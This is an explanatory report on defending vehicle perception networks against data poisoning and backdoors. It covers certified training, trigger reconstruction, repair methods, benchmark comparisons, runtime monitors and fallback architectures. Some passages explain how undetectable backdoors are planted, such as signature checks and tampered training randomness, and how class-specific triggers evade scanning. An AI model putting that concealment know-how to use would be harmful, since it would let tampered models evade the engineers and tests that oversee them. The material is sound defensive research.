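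An f-divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, here those of the noisy samples with and without the attack. Suppose the attacker alters $m$ of $S$ training images by at most $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ each and adds a trigger of size at most $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$. For samples of $b$ images and normally distributed noise of strength $\sigma$, one such limit on the difference is

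$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{b} \text{Binom}\Big(s;\, b, \frac{m}{S}\Big)\left[\,2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,\epsilon_{\text{train}}^2 + \epsilon_{\text{test}}^2}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right]$$

Here $s$ is the number of poisoned images in a sample, the binomial term is the probability of that number, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. No class can gain or lose more than a share $\tau$ of the votes, so poisoning cannot change the prediction if the winning class leads by more than $2\tau$. Rose and Oprea also use other divergences, which can give tighter limits.

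The ensemble consisted of 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. On the task of telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, it kept a certified accuracy above 45% with 2% of the training images altered. An earlier method that used noise without sampling certified nothing when more than 0.5% of the images were altered. The certificates cover altered examples but not inserted or deleted ones, and each holds with 99.9% confidence because the vote shares are estimates.

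The permitted triggers are also far smaller than a sticker. On CIFAR-10, the limit on the size of a change was 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, a 4-by-4-pixel sticker that changes every colour value by half its range makes a change of about 3.5. On MNIST, the advantage of adding noise almost disappeared once the permitted change to a training image reached 2.

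### Detectors, driving software and pretrained weights

The voting methods above each produce a single class label, whereas an object detector outputs a list of boxes. Fifty detectors may draw fifty slightly different boxes around one pedestrian, so the team has to decide which boxes agree. The team could reduce detection to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a detector reports a pedestrian in a fixed area ahead of the car. One training-set change would still alter at most one detector's answer, so the same proof would apply. It would cover whether a pedestrian is present, but not their exact position or speed.

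A similar argument applies to steering. If 51 separately trained networks each output an angle and the car uses the median, changing nine of those angles can move the result by at most nine places in the sorted list. The guarantee is useful only if the angles in the middle of that list are close together.

Certificates for individual frames don't automatically protect the whole drive. If every frame has a certificate of at least nine, an attacker with nine changes can't alter any of those outputs. But a driving system processes many frames a second, and the same attacker might alter the output for any frame with a lower certificate. Prediction and planning networks need their own certificates if they learn from data that someone could have poisoned. Running 50 copies of a model may be practical for a small sign classifier but probably isn't for a lidar detector.

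Pretrained weights are a more basic problem. If all 50 models start from the same downloaded network, a backdoor in it can affect every vote, and the certificate covers only the data the team divided among the models. The steering experiment has the same gap because it treats the pretrained network as clean. To cover web-scraped pretraining data, a team would have to partition that data too and train every model from scratch.

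Any step that uses the whole dataset can break the proof in the same way. Levine and Feizi started from standard training code that scaled the images in each partition with averages from the full training set. One poisoned image could have influenced every model through those averages, so they calculated them separately for each partition. If the team first runs a statistical screen such as spectral signatures on the full dataset, one poisoned image could change which other images the screen removes, and so affect many partitions. The team should either screen each partition separately or accept that the certificate applies only to tampering after the screening.

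### When a certificate is worth its cost

Training with a proven limit probably isn't worth using for the sign recogniser's main training run. Zhao and Wressnegger's undefended network reached 98.4% accuracy on the same benchmark, which suggests the team would lose about nine percentage points. The guarantee would also cover fewer poisoned images than one doctored sign supplies. Source controls and a method such as ABCS would be a better use of the effort, even without a proof.

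The case for using this training is stronger against false labels from the labelling contractors. Certifying half of the test images against 99 false labels lowered accuracy by about two points in the same comparison, and the 200 models are simple classifiers that share one set of features. The team would still have to compare this with the cost of having a second contractor label every image.

Certificates also suit easy tasks with plenty of data, because the data can be split into many partitions. A carmaker might train a separate ensemble only to decide whether an image shows a stop sign, and use it to check the 43-class network's answer. With hundreds of thousands of images from many different signs, each model could train on enough examples to be accurate, and the certificate might be large enough to cover a few doctored signs.

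## Inspecting the trained model and choosing between defences

A downloaded network may already contain a backdoor, and a network trained on screened data may have learned one from examples that the screening missed. The team should therefore examine every trained network before release. Some methods search the network for a trigger. Others try to remove a backdoor without retraining from scratch.

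### Reconstructing the trigger

A backdoor is a shortcut. A small sticker is enough to turn any sign into a speed-limit sign, while a clean network would need a much larger change to the image. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, look for such shortcuts one class at a time. They describe a possible trigger by a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel of an image $x$:

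$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

For each class $t$, the program then searches for the smallest mask that sends images of all other classes to $t$:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i'),\, t\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

The first term is small when the network classifies the altered images as $t$, and the second is small when the mask covers few pixels. Raising $\lambda$ step by step shrinks the mask. The program repeats the search for every class and flags any class whose mask is abnormally small.

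Suppose the masks for the sign recogniser's 43 classes have a median size of 80 pixels, half of them are within 10 pixels of that median, and the mask for one speed-limit class is only 12 pixels. A common outlier test divides a mask's distance from the median by 1.48 times the median deviation, which is 10 pixels here, and flags results above 2. The speed-limit class scores 68 / 14.8, or about 4.6, so the team would investigate it. The reconstructed pattern also roughly shows the trigger, which the team can look for in its training images.

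The method needs the network's weights and a set of correctly labelled images, but no poisoned examples. It assumes the trigger is small and works on most classes. An attacker who cares only about stop signs could train a backdoor that doesn't work on other signs, and a search for one change that affects every class might then find nothing unusual. The team can cover this case by running the search on stop signs alone, once for each of the other 42 classes.

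Triggers that aren't patches, such as a slight warping of the whole image, are harder to reconstruct because they don't fit the mask-and-pattern formula. *BEAGLE* (2023) reports that trigger reconstruction becomes ineffective when the defender doesn't know what kind of attack to expect. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) attribute the problem to the narrow assumptions of earlier methods and propose a search that covers several kinds of trigger.

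Trigger reconstruction may still be the best inspection method available. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) sum up a US intelligence research programme that ran backdoor-detection contests for several years. They consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models. Statistical tests on the weights are faster, but work best when the model is small and the tester has reference models to compare it with.

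The contests also showed that clean models can develop similar weaknesses, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass, so a small reconstructed trigger does not prove sabotage. The team still has to fix the weakness, because an attacker could exploit it either way.

### What changes for object detectors

Searching an object detector for a backdoor means covering more possibilities than searching a sign recogniser, because a detector outputs many boxes per image instead of one answer. A backdoor might make the detector miss one pedestrian, label cyclists as cars, or affect every object in the scene at once. ODSCAN, a scanner that Reese and colleagues describe, reconstructs a trigger for each pair of original and target classes, which comes to 90 pairs for a detector with ten classes.

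*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents DistScan, a method that avoids the search. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, and a filter called non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. The researchers found that a backdoor changes how often each class appears among the unfiltered boxes, even in images without the trigger. DistScan compares these frequencies with those of the training data.

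In tests on two collections of everyday photographs, with attacks that affect all objects in a scene, DistScan's average detection accuracy was 27 percentage points higher than that of the best applicable existing method. DistScan requires the class frequencies of the original training data, which the supplier of a downloaded model may not disclose. Retraining the detector on a different mix of scenes would probably change how often it predicts each class, so a carmaker that adapts a detector to its own roads should run the test first.

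### Repairing the network

Fine-pruning, one of the earliest defences, relies on the idea that a backdoor uses neurons that clean images rarely activate. The team runs clean images through the network, removes the least active neurons until accuracy starts to fall, and briefly retrains the rest on clean data. Fine-pruning works poorly if the backdoor shares neurons with the real task. When Wang, Yao and colleagues applied it to a network trained on the German sign benchmark, the network's accuracy fell rapidly.

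Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the suspect network. The team first retrains one copy on a small clean dataset to make a teacher, then retrains the other on the same data while pushing its inner-layer activations towards the teacher's. NAD works only if the first retraining weakens the backdoor, since otherwise the teacher passes it on.

Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, penalise movement towards the attacker's target class. Their method, PGBD, works as follows:

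1. Run Neural Cleanse to find the likely target class $t$.
2. Compute a typical set of activations for each class $c$, called its prototype $P_c$, from clean images.
3. Retrain the network on the clean images with an added penalty.

The penalised loss for an image $x$ of class $c$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \cos\big(\nabla \|f(x) - P_c\|^2,\; P_t - P_c\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the image's activations in a late layer. The gradient points from the prototype towards the image. The penalty is therefore largest when an image's activations lie away from their own prototype in the direction of the target class, which is where a trigger would push them.

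Amula and colleagues compared several repairs on the German sign benchmark with about 1% of the training images poisoned, the same rate as the sign recogniser's budget. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate:

| Trigger | No repair | Ordinary retraining | NAD | PGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 96.6% / 84% | 98.0% / 52% | 97.8% / 57% | 97.3% / 0% |
| Optimised patch (Trojan) | 98.2% / 100% | 98.7% / 100% | 96.9% / 0.2% | 96.5% / 0.1% |
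| Faint overlay (Blended) | 98.7% / 96% | 98.5% / 95% | 96.4% / 36% | 86.2% / 0.7% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 98.0% / 82% | 99.2% / 32% | 99.2% / 42% | 97.1% / 0.3% |

Ordinary retraining on clean images left every backdoor at least partly working, so a carmaker can't assume that adapting a downloaded network to its own signs will remove a backdoor. PGBD stopped all four attacks, but accuracy fell by 12 points on the faint-overlay attack.

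PGBD also worked against triggers that were real objects, while NAD and most other repairs did poorly against them. In a face-recognition test with sunglasses as the trigger, PGBD cut the attack success rate from 86% to 5%, but it also reduced accuracy from 93% to 72%. Amula and colleagues tested PGBD against an attack designed to hide poisoned images among clean ones, but not against one designed to defeat PGBD itself.

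| Method | Access | Clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights | Correctly labelled test images |
| DistScan | The detector's unfiltered predictions | Images without the trigger, plus the training set's class frequencies |
| Fine-pruning | Weights, with permission to change them | Enough images to measure activity and retrain |
| NAD | Weights, with permission to change them | About 5% of the training set |
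| PGBD | Weights, with permission to change them | About 5% of the training set |

For the sign recogniser, 5% is 2,150 images, or 50 per class. They should come from the trusted set, because a few poisoned images can undo a repair, as Zeng and colleagues found with I-BAU.

### How defences perform outside their own papers

Published tables are a poor basis for choosing between these methods. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Over 73% of the papers tested their defence on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet-1K. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, and about 5% reported the defence's running time. Most of the attacks tested used false labels and visible triggers.

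Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, which took over 170 days of computing. They tested 16 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four network architectures and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. They also ran the defences on unpoisoned data. These are some of the averages at a poisoning rate of 1%:

| Defence | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success | ImageNet-1K accuracy | ImageNet-1K attack success |
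|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, unpoisoned data | 80% | – | 69% | – |
| Meta-Sift | 12% | 23% | 71% | 0.2% |
| NAD | 65% | 33% | 0.1% | 50% |
| I-BAU | 40% | 25% | 2% | 0.9% |
| PDB | 65% | 37% | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| Spectral signatures | 58% | 64% | 16% | 85% |
| Trap and Replace | 55% | 18% | 15% | 3% |

On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift, which selects images that are probably clean, combined high accuracy with an attack success rate near zero. I-BAU also had a low attack success rate, but this doesn't show that it is a useful defence, because the resulting network misclassified 98% of images.

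Meta-Sift's result covers only attacks with false labels. The clean-label attack, Narcissus, succeeded less than 2% of the time on ImageNet-1K even without a defence. It can poison only images of the target class, and each class makes up about 0.1% of that dataset. On CIFAR-100, where Narcissus succeeded 47% to 84% of the time without a defence, Meta-Sift and another method, AIBD, stopped it only by reducing accuracy below 10%. Trap and Replace offered the most usable compromise, with 53% accuracy and an attack success rate of 22%.

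It isn't clear why Meta-Sift did so badly on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy was only 13% even on unpoisoned data. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. Chance also affected the results. When they repeated one experiment ten times, accuracy barely changed for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

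The inspection methods had a similar weakness. Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and a third detector, BAN, detected models with successful BadNets backdoors but missed those with successful Narcissus backdoors.

Given these results, the type of attack matters more to a vehicle team than a defence's rank in a table. A defence tested only against false labels has not been shown to work against doctored roadside signs, which make up most of the sign recogniser's poisoning budget. Results for the same method can also differ greatly between studies. On CIFAR-100, I-BAU kept accuracy above 61% and attack success below 8% in tests by Amula and colleagues, who used one architecture, but did much worse in the averages reported by Abad and colleagues.

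The team can use published tables to make a shortlist, leaving out methods with no clean-label results or no accuracy figures for unpoisoned data. It then has to test the shortlisted methods on its own images. A method's failure on ImageNet-1K is weaker evidence against using it for a 43-class sign recogniser than for a large detector.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker trains the model, as an outside contractor might, and delivers it to the customer.

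Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If the least significant digits of an input contain a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. A tester who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find even one on which the altered model differs from the original.

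The second construction stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the standard training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Telling the backdoored model from a clean one would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The proof covers two simple kinds of model built on random features, not the deep networks that cars use.

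These results don't show that someone who can only poison data could hide a backdoor equally well. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the attempt would probably fail, because methods such as spectral signatures can detect the traces it leaves. The signature backdoor would also be hard to trigger with a roadside object, since a camera is unlikely to record the exact digits it needs, but an attacker who could alter the image inside the car could insert them directly.

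The customer can supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the contractor ran the agreed program, but such proofs take far more computing than the training itself. Adding noise to each input can disrupt a trigger if the customer knows how large the trigger might be. Further training may not help, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule, so that $f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$ for any $r$. Instead of querying the model on $x$, the user can pick $r$ at random, query the model on $x+r$ and $r$, and subtract the second answer from the first. Neither query contains the attacker's trigger, except by chance. This works only if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure,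 and nobody knows of one for images of stop signs.

A more recent reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. Planting such a backdoor requires the training program to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same program and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

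Kaneko tested this on four language models with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on a single position, the attacker's model applied it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, neither did better than guessing.

The argument is of limited use to the sign recogniser's team. The defender needs representative examples of triggered inputs, and a team that doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have them. The proof also doesn't cover doctored roadside signs, because their labels are correct and the trigger enters through the images.

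### Choosing by origin

The right combination depends on how much of the training process the team controls.

| What the team starts with | Before and during training | After training | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own data | Source controls, two screens, ABCS | Neural Cleanse on all classes and on stop signs alone | Clean-label triggers |
| Data it bought or downloaded | The same, plus blind relabelling of a sample; train once with this data and once without | Compare the two networks' reconstructed triggers | Poison that the publisher spread throughout the data |
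| Downloaded weights | Check the supplier; ask for a training run the team can reproduce | Neural Cleanse or DistScan, then PGBD | A backdoor that no test can find |

If the team trains on its own data, it can remove poisoned examples and retrain, so inspecting the finished network is a final check. ABCS, which trains on the images that are hardest for the network, is a reasonable first choice because it reduced accuracy only slightly on the sign benchmark.

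If the team buys training images, training a second network without them can help trace a problem. If Neural Cleanse finds a small trigger only in the network trained with the purchased images, those images are the likely source. This comparison would miss a backdoor whose trigger Neural Cleanse can't reconstruct, and the network trained on less data may be less accurate for some classes.

Downloaded weights need the most caution, because a supplier who controlled the training may have deliberately hidden a backdoor in them. A clean inspection result then shows only that the supplier didn't use a familiar kind of trigger. For functions that can brake or steer the car, the team should prefer weights it trained itself, at least where it has enough data.

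### Testing with planted poison

The team should test its chosen combination on backdoors it has planted itself:

1. Copy the dataset and add known poison. For the sign recogniser, this could be one doctored sign, ten doctored signs, 50 false labels and, as the worst case, the whole poisoning budget in one class.
2. Train a network without any defence and confirm that the backdoor works. Otherwise the defence will get credit for stopping an attack that had already failed.
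3. Fix the defence's settings, then run it on the poisoned copies and on an unpoisoned one.
4. Repeat each test with several random seeds and report the worst result as well as the average.
5. Give a colleague full details of the defence and ask them to design an attack that gets past it.

For each run, the team records attack success rate, accuracy in each class and in rare conditions, and computing time. If none of 300 triggered test images fools the network, the true success rate could still be about 1% at 95% confidence, or higher if the images show only a few different signs. The team should also photograph some real stickers, because a digital patch doesn't change with distance and light. The team should store the poisoned copies separately so that nobody trains a production model on them by mistake.

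### When to retrain from scratch

If the team finds a backdoor and has the training data, it should normally retrain from scratch. According to Reese and colleagues, the problem of removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still unsolved, and defenders can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. A sign recogniser is small enough that avoiding this uncertainty is worth the compute needed to retrain it.

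Retraining helps only if the poisoned data has been removed. The team has to trace the poisoned images to a car, contractor or supplier, remove everything that could have come from the same source, and retrain from new random weights or weights it has reason to trust. If it can't find the source, it should go back to a dataset version from before the suspected tampering, or leave out the least trusted data.

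Repair makes sense when retraining isn't possible, for example when the team has a large pretrained network but not its training data. It can also be a temporary fix for cars already on the road. In both cases the team should run the planted-poison tests on the repair method and check the repaired network for the original trigger and new ones.

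## Deciding what a monitor must catch and how the vehicle responds

A network that passes every check before release will still misread some signs on the road, because of a hidden backdoor or an ordinary mistake. A runtime monitor helps only if it raises the alarm in time for the car to avoid the consequences. The team therefore starts with the accident it wants to prevent and uses it to determine what the monitor must detect, how quickly, and how many false alarms it may raise.

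### From a hazard to a requirement

Suppose the car is driving at 100 km/h on a country road and the sign recogniser misreads a stop sign. The hazard is that the car enters the junction without stopping. "The monitor shall detect recognition errors" is too vague to test, so the team adds detail step by step:

1. List the wrong outputs that lead to the hazard. Reading "stop" as a speed limit does, but confusing two speed limits does not.
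2. State when the error matters. One misread frame far from the junction is harmless if later frames are correct.
3. Set the share of these errors that the monitor must catch. If the recogniser misreads one stop sign in 1,000 throughout the approach, and the safety analysis allows the car to miss one in 100,000, the monitor has to catch 99%.
4. Set a time limit for the alarm and a maximum rate of false alarms.
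5. Decide what the car does after an alarm.

The finished requirement might cover driving on a dry road at up to 100 km/h. In at least 99% of cases where the vehicle misreads a stop sign, the monitor would have to raise an alarm within 0.6 seconds of the sign becoming legible. It would be allowed no more than one false alarm in ten hours of driving.

A single monitor may not catch 99% of misreadings. In the runway-detection experiment by Dario and colleagues, three monitors together caught only about half of the images the model got wrong. The team could add a map of known stop signs. If the monitor and the map each catch 90% of the misreadings, and their misses are independent, together they catch 99%.

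Ferreira and colleagues ask how to derive monitor requirements from safety objectives, and Dario and colleagues still count this among the field's open problems. It requires translating a safety analysis about junctions and collisions into checks on pixels, activations and outputs, the only data available to the monitor.

### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues classify monitors by the threat that each is meant to detect:

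| Monitor | What it checks | What it reads | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Whether the system was designed for the current conditions | Mostly other sensors, such as GPS or a rain sensor | Before the model |
| OOD | Whether the input resembles the training data | The image, sometimes with other sensor data | Before the model |
| OMS | Whether this model is likely to be wrong on this input | The model's activations or outputs | During or after the model's calculation |

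Most ODD monitors apply written rules, so engineers can verify them like ordinary software. OMS monitors look for signs of error, such as unusual activations, low confidence or an object that disappears for one frame.

Many published "OOD detectors" use the model's activations, and Dario and colleagues classify these detectors as OMS monitors. An unusual activation can come from a strange image or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and the monitor can't distinguish the two cases.

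A snow-covered sign could fall into any of the three categories. If the carmaker has excluded snow from the ODD, a rule based on temperature and precipitation can reject the conditions during a snowfall. The same rule would raise no alarm if the next morning is clear and dry but snow is still stuck to the sign. If the training set contains no snowy signs, the sign is then an OOD threat of the kind Dario and colleagues call a covariate shift, in which familiar content looks different. If the training set does contain snowy signs and the recogniser misreads this one, only an OMS monitor is designed to catch the error.

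An unknown vehicle type, such as a three-wheeled delivery van that went on sale after the team collected its data, is a semantic shift because the content is new. The image may have normal brightness and contrast, so an OOD monitor has to analyse what the image shows. An ODD rule is unlikely to help unless the carmaker has listed every permitted kind of vehicle.

If the detector misses an ordinary pedestrian, in daylight and everyday clothes, neither the ODD check nor the OOD check will flag the input. An OMS monitor may miss the error too. The one in the runway experiment examines the activations behind each box the detector reports, and a missed pedestrian has no box. To catch the error, the team would need a monitor that compares the detector's output with earlier frames or with data from another sensor.

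Dario and colleagues run the three monitors in series, in the order shown in the table. Filtering out damaged or unfamiliar images first is useful because their OMS monitor performed poorly on blurred and noisy ones. But each monitor adds false alarms. With all three running, the system rejected 31% of all images even though the model had got them right.

### The alarm budget

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. Teams often set a monitor's threshold so that it rejects a small share of normal frames. If that share is 5%, the monitor raises 5,400 false alarms an hour.

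One remedy is to raise an alarm only after the monitor rejects three frames in a row. If frames were independent, this would happen by chance with probability $0.05^3$, or about 13.5 times an hour. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever caused one rejection, such as low sun or an odd shadow, is usually still there in the next frame.

Suppose that after a rejected frame, the next is also rejected 80% of the time. The 5,400 rejected frames then form about 1,080 runs, and 64% of those runs last at least three frames. The car would get about 690 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds.

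The team should work backward from the number of false alarms it can accept. Ten hours of driving contain 1.08 million frames. If frames were independent, the monitor could reject about 1% of normal ones and still raise only one false alarm in that time. With the 80% correlation, it could reject only about one in 138,000. Such a strict threshold would probably let many real errors through. The team has to measure false alarms on continuous recordings because shuffling the test images removes the correlation.

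Waiting for consecutive rejections can also delay or prevent real alarms. Suppose a monitor has a 60% chance of rejecting each frame that the model gets wrong, independent of the other frames. Over five such frames, it rejects three in a row only 39% of the time, but at least three of the five 68% of the time. The three-of-five rule catches more errors, but if the monitor also independently rejects 5% of normal frames, that rule would trigger by chance on about 125 frames an hour, compared with 13.5 for the three-in-a-row rule.

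Running a monitor only at relevant moments reduces false alarms without loosening the threshold. If a sign is in view for 2% of the drive, the sign monitor checks 2,160 frames an hour instead of 108,000.

### The time budget

At 100 km/h the car travels 27.8 metres a second. Waiting for three frames takes a tenth of a second and costs 2.8 metres. Braking at 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, then takes

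$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{27.8^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 64 \text{ metres.}$$

The frame rate also affects the delay. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng et al., 2023) gives the example of a perception system that processes ten frames a second and repeatedly misses an object. If the monitor takes too long to notice, even full braking can't prevent a collision. At that frame rate, three frames take 0.3 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 8.3 metres.

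Safety engineers call the available time the fault-tolerant time interval. It is the shortest time from the start of a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Suppose the stop sign becomes legible 90 metres before the stop line and the recogniser misreads it from the first frame. The interval is then the 3.2 seconds the car would take to reach the line.

The monitor can use only a small part of that interval for detection. The car needs 64 of the 90 metres to brake, so it has to start braking within about 0.9 seconds. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the monitor has 0.6 seconds, or 18 frames, to process the images and confirm the error. This calculation sets the time limit in the requirement.

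The weather that causes the error often lengthens the braking distance too. On a snowy road that allows only 3 m/s² of deceleration, the car needs 129 metres to stop, so even an alarm on the first legible frame comes too late. To stop in time with the same delays for three frames and for the brakes, the car would already have to be driving at less than about 80 km/h. An ODD monitor that detects snow early and lowers the speed can therefore prevent an accident that a monitor on the sign recogniser can't.

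### What the car can do after an alarm

The right response depends on what has failed. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes a diagnostic graph that relates the results of checks to the modules that might be at fault. For example, if the camera and lidar disagree about an obstacle, one of them is wrong, and a comparison with radar may show which. In simulations with Apollo, an open-source driving system, the monitors found faults better than the baseline methods and needed very little extra computing.

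**Discarding the frame** is the mildest response. The planner relies on objects tracked in earlier frames until the next good frame arrives. This works for a brief flash of glare, but if the monitor rejects every frame of a snow-covered sign, the planner never receives the sign. The team therefore has to limit how many frames the car may discard before switching to another response.

**Using another sensor** lets the car keep detecting its surroundings, provided that sensor doesn't have the same problem. Fog, for example, can affect both cameras and lidar. Running a complete second perception system may also take too much computing. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) proposes a check that needs less computing and uses lidar measurements and each object's past motion to find errors in the object's estimated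 distance or speed. The sign recogniser would need a map or a second camera model, because lidar geometry doesn't show what a flat sign says.

**Slowing down** gives the car more time, whatever triggered the monitor. Reducing speed from 100 to 70 km/h cuts the braking distance from about 64 metres to about 32. But a sudden slowdown on a busy motorway can cause a rear-end collision, and a driver may switch the system off after several false alarms.

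**Handing over to the driver** is too slow for many emergencies. At 100 km/h, a car travels 139 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to look up, understand the scene and act. Handover suits problems the monitor can detect well in advance, such as thickening fog. It is not available in a vehicle without a driver.

**A minimal-risk manoeuvre** brings the car to a controlled stop. Stopping on the hard shoulder is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but the car must perceive the traffic beside it to get there. If a failure leaves the car without reliable perception, it may have to stop in its lane, where another vehicle could hit it.

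The team can combine these responses by giving each a different alarm threshold. The car might discard a frame several times a minute without anyone noticing, slow down after half a second of rejected frames, and stop only if the problem continues. Each response then has its own false-alarm limit.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), detects when its cameras have poor visibility. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and the driver has to supervise it. A separate function, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, is supposed to detect this and warn the driver, but its warnings may come too late or not at all.

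NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By the time NHTSA closed the evaluation, in a 2026 document of the same title, it had narrowed the problem to the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, and had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

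In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to the system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars.

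NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Its opening summary for this phase (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six recent incidents to examine. The true number of crashes may be higher, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks for the figures that make up a time budget: how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after the obstruction appears, to alert the driver, and to disengage after the alert. It also asks for counts of correct and false alarms, and asks whether changes that reduced false braking made the system miss more real problems.

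NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asks whether several public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". If a carmaker designed a system for all conditions, an ODD monitor would have no limit to check.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. The case still appeared to be open in early October, with no recall reported. Opening an engineering analysis does not establish that the cars have a defect. Electrek, a news site, reports that NHTSA typically completes this phase within 18 months, which would be by about September 2027. NHTSA's documents contain no sign of poisoned data. The case is relevant because handing control to the driver works only if the alarm leaves the driver enough time, and NHTSA suspects that some drivers didn't know they had to intervene.

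### The Simplex architecture

A car can also hand control to a second controller instead of a driver. The Simplex architecture has three parts: a complex controller that normally drives, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The simple controller might only keep the car in its lane and brake. Engineers work out the set of situations from which it can always keep the car safe. In every control cycle, the switch checks whether the complex controller's next command would take the car outside that set, and gives control to the simple controller if it would.

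Suppose the car is approaching a stationary queue at 100 km/h. The simple controller needs 64 metres to brake. If a control cycle takes 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 11 metres before it starts braking. The switch therefore has to act while the gap is at least 75 metres. It should return control only at a clearly larger gap, so that the car doesn't alternate between the two controllers.

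The complex controller can be an unverified neural network, because the proof doesn't depend on it. Even a poisoned planning network could not drive the car into the queue, as long as the switch and the simple controller receive the correct distance. But if all three parts use the same poisoned detector and it reports an empty road, the switch never acts. When perception is learned, the fallback therefore needs its own way of measuring the surroundings.

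### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture with a separate fallback for perception. Normally, several different AI models process the sensor data, and a voter excludes any that disagree with the majority. The fallback uses no machine learning. It clusters nearby lidar points and fits simple shapes to the clusters within fixed size limits, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

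Two monitors control these parts. The Function Monitor compares the models' outputs only for objects inside a safety zone that depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. This avoids alarms about distant objects that don't matter. The permitted differences in class, distance and size come from the hazard analysis. The Anomaly Monitor checks the camera image for anything unlike the training data and is meant to switch the car to the fallback if it finds something. A person in a remote control centre can also intervene.

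The researchers tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one scene, they attached a poster of a car to a box. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model detected no vehicle. The Function Monitor triggered an emergency stop when the box entered the safety zone. With only two models, the monitor could detect the disagreement but had no majority to resolve it.

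In the other scene, a person lay on the road in front of the car. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car made an emergency stop. After the researchers retrained the perception model with the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. Repeating the same scene doesn't show that the model would recognise other people lying on other roads. Aslam and colleagues also don't report what the car did in the repeat run instead of making an emergency stop.

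The evaluation consists of these staged scenes and gives no error rates, although the abstract refers to extensive vehicle testing. The researchers tested each monitor separately and acknowledge that they have not yet validated the automatic switch to the fallback. The fallback may work poorly in the scene that is supposed to activate it, because a person lying down may not match a shape designed for a standing pedestrian.

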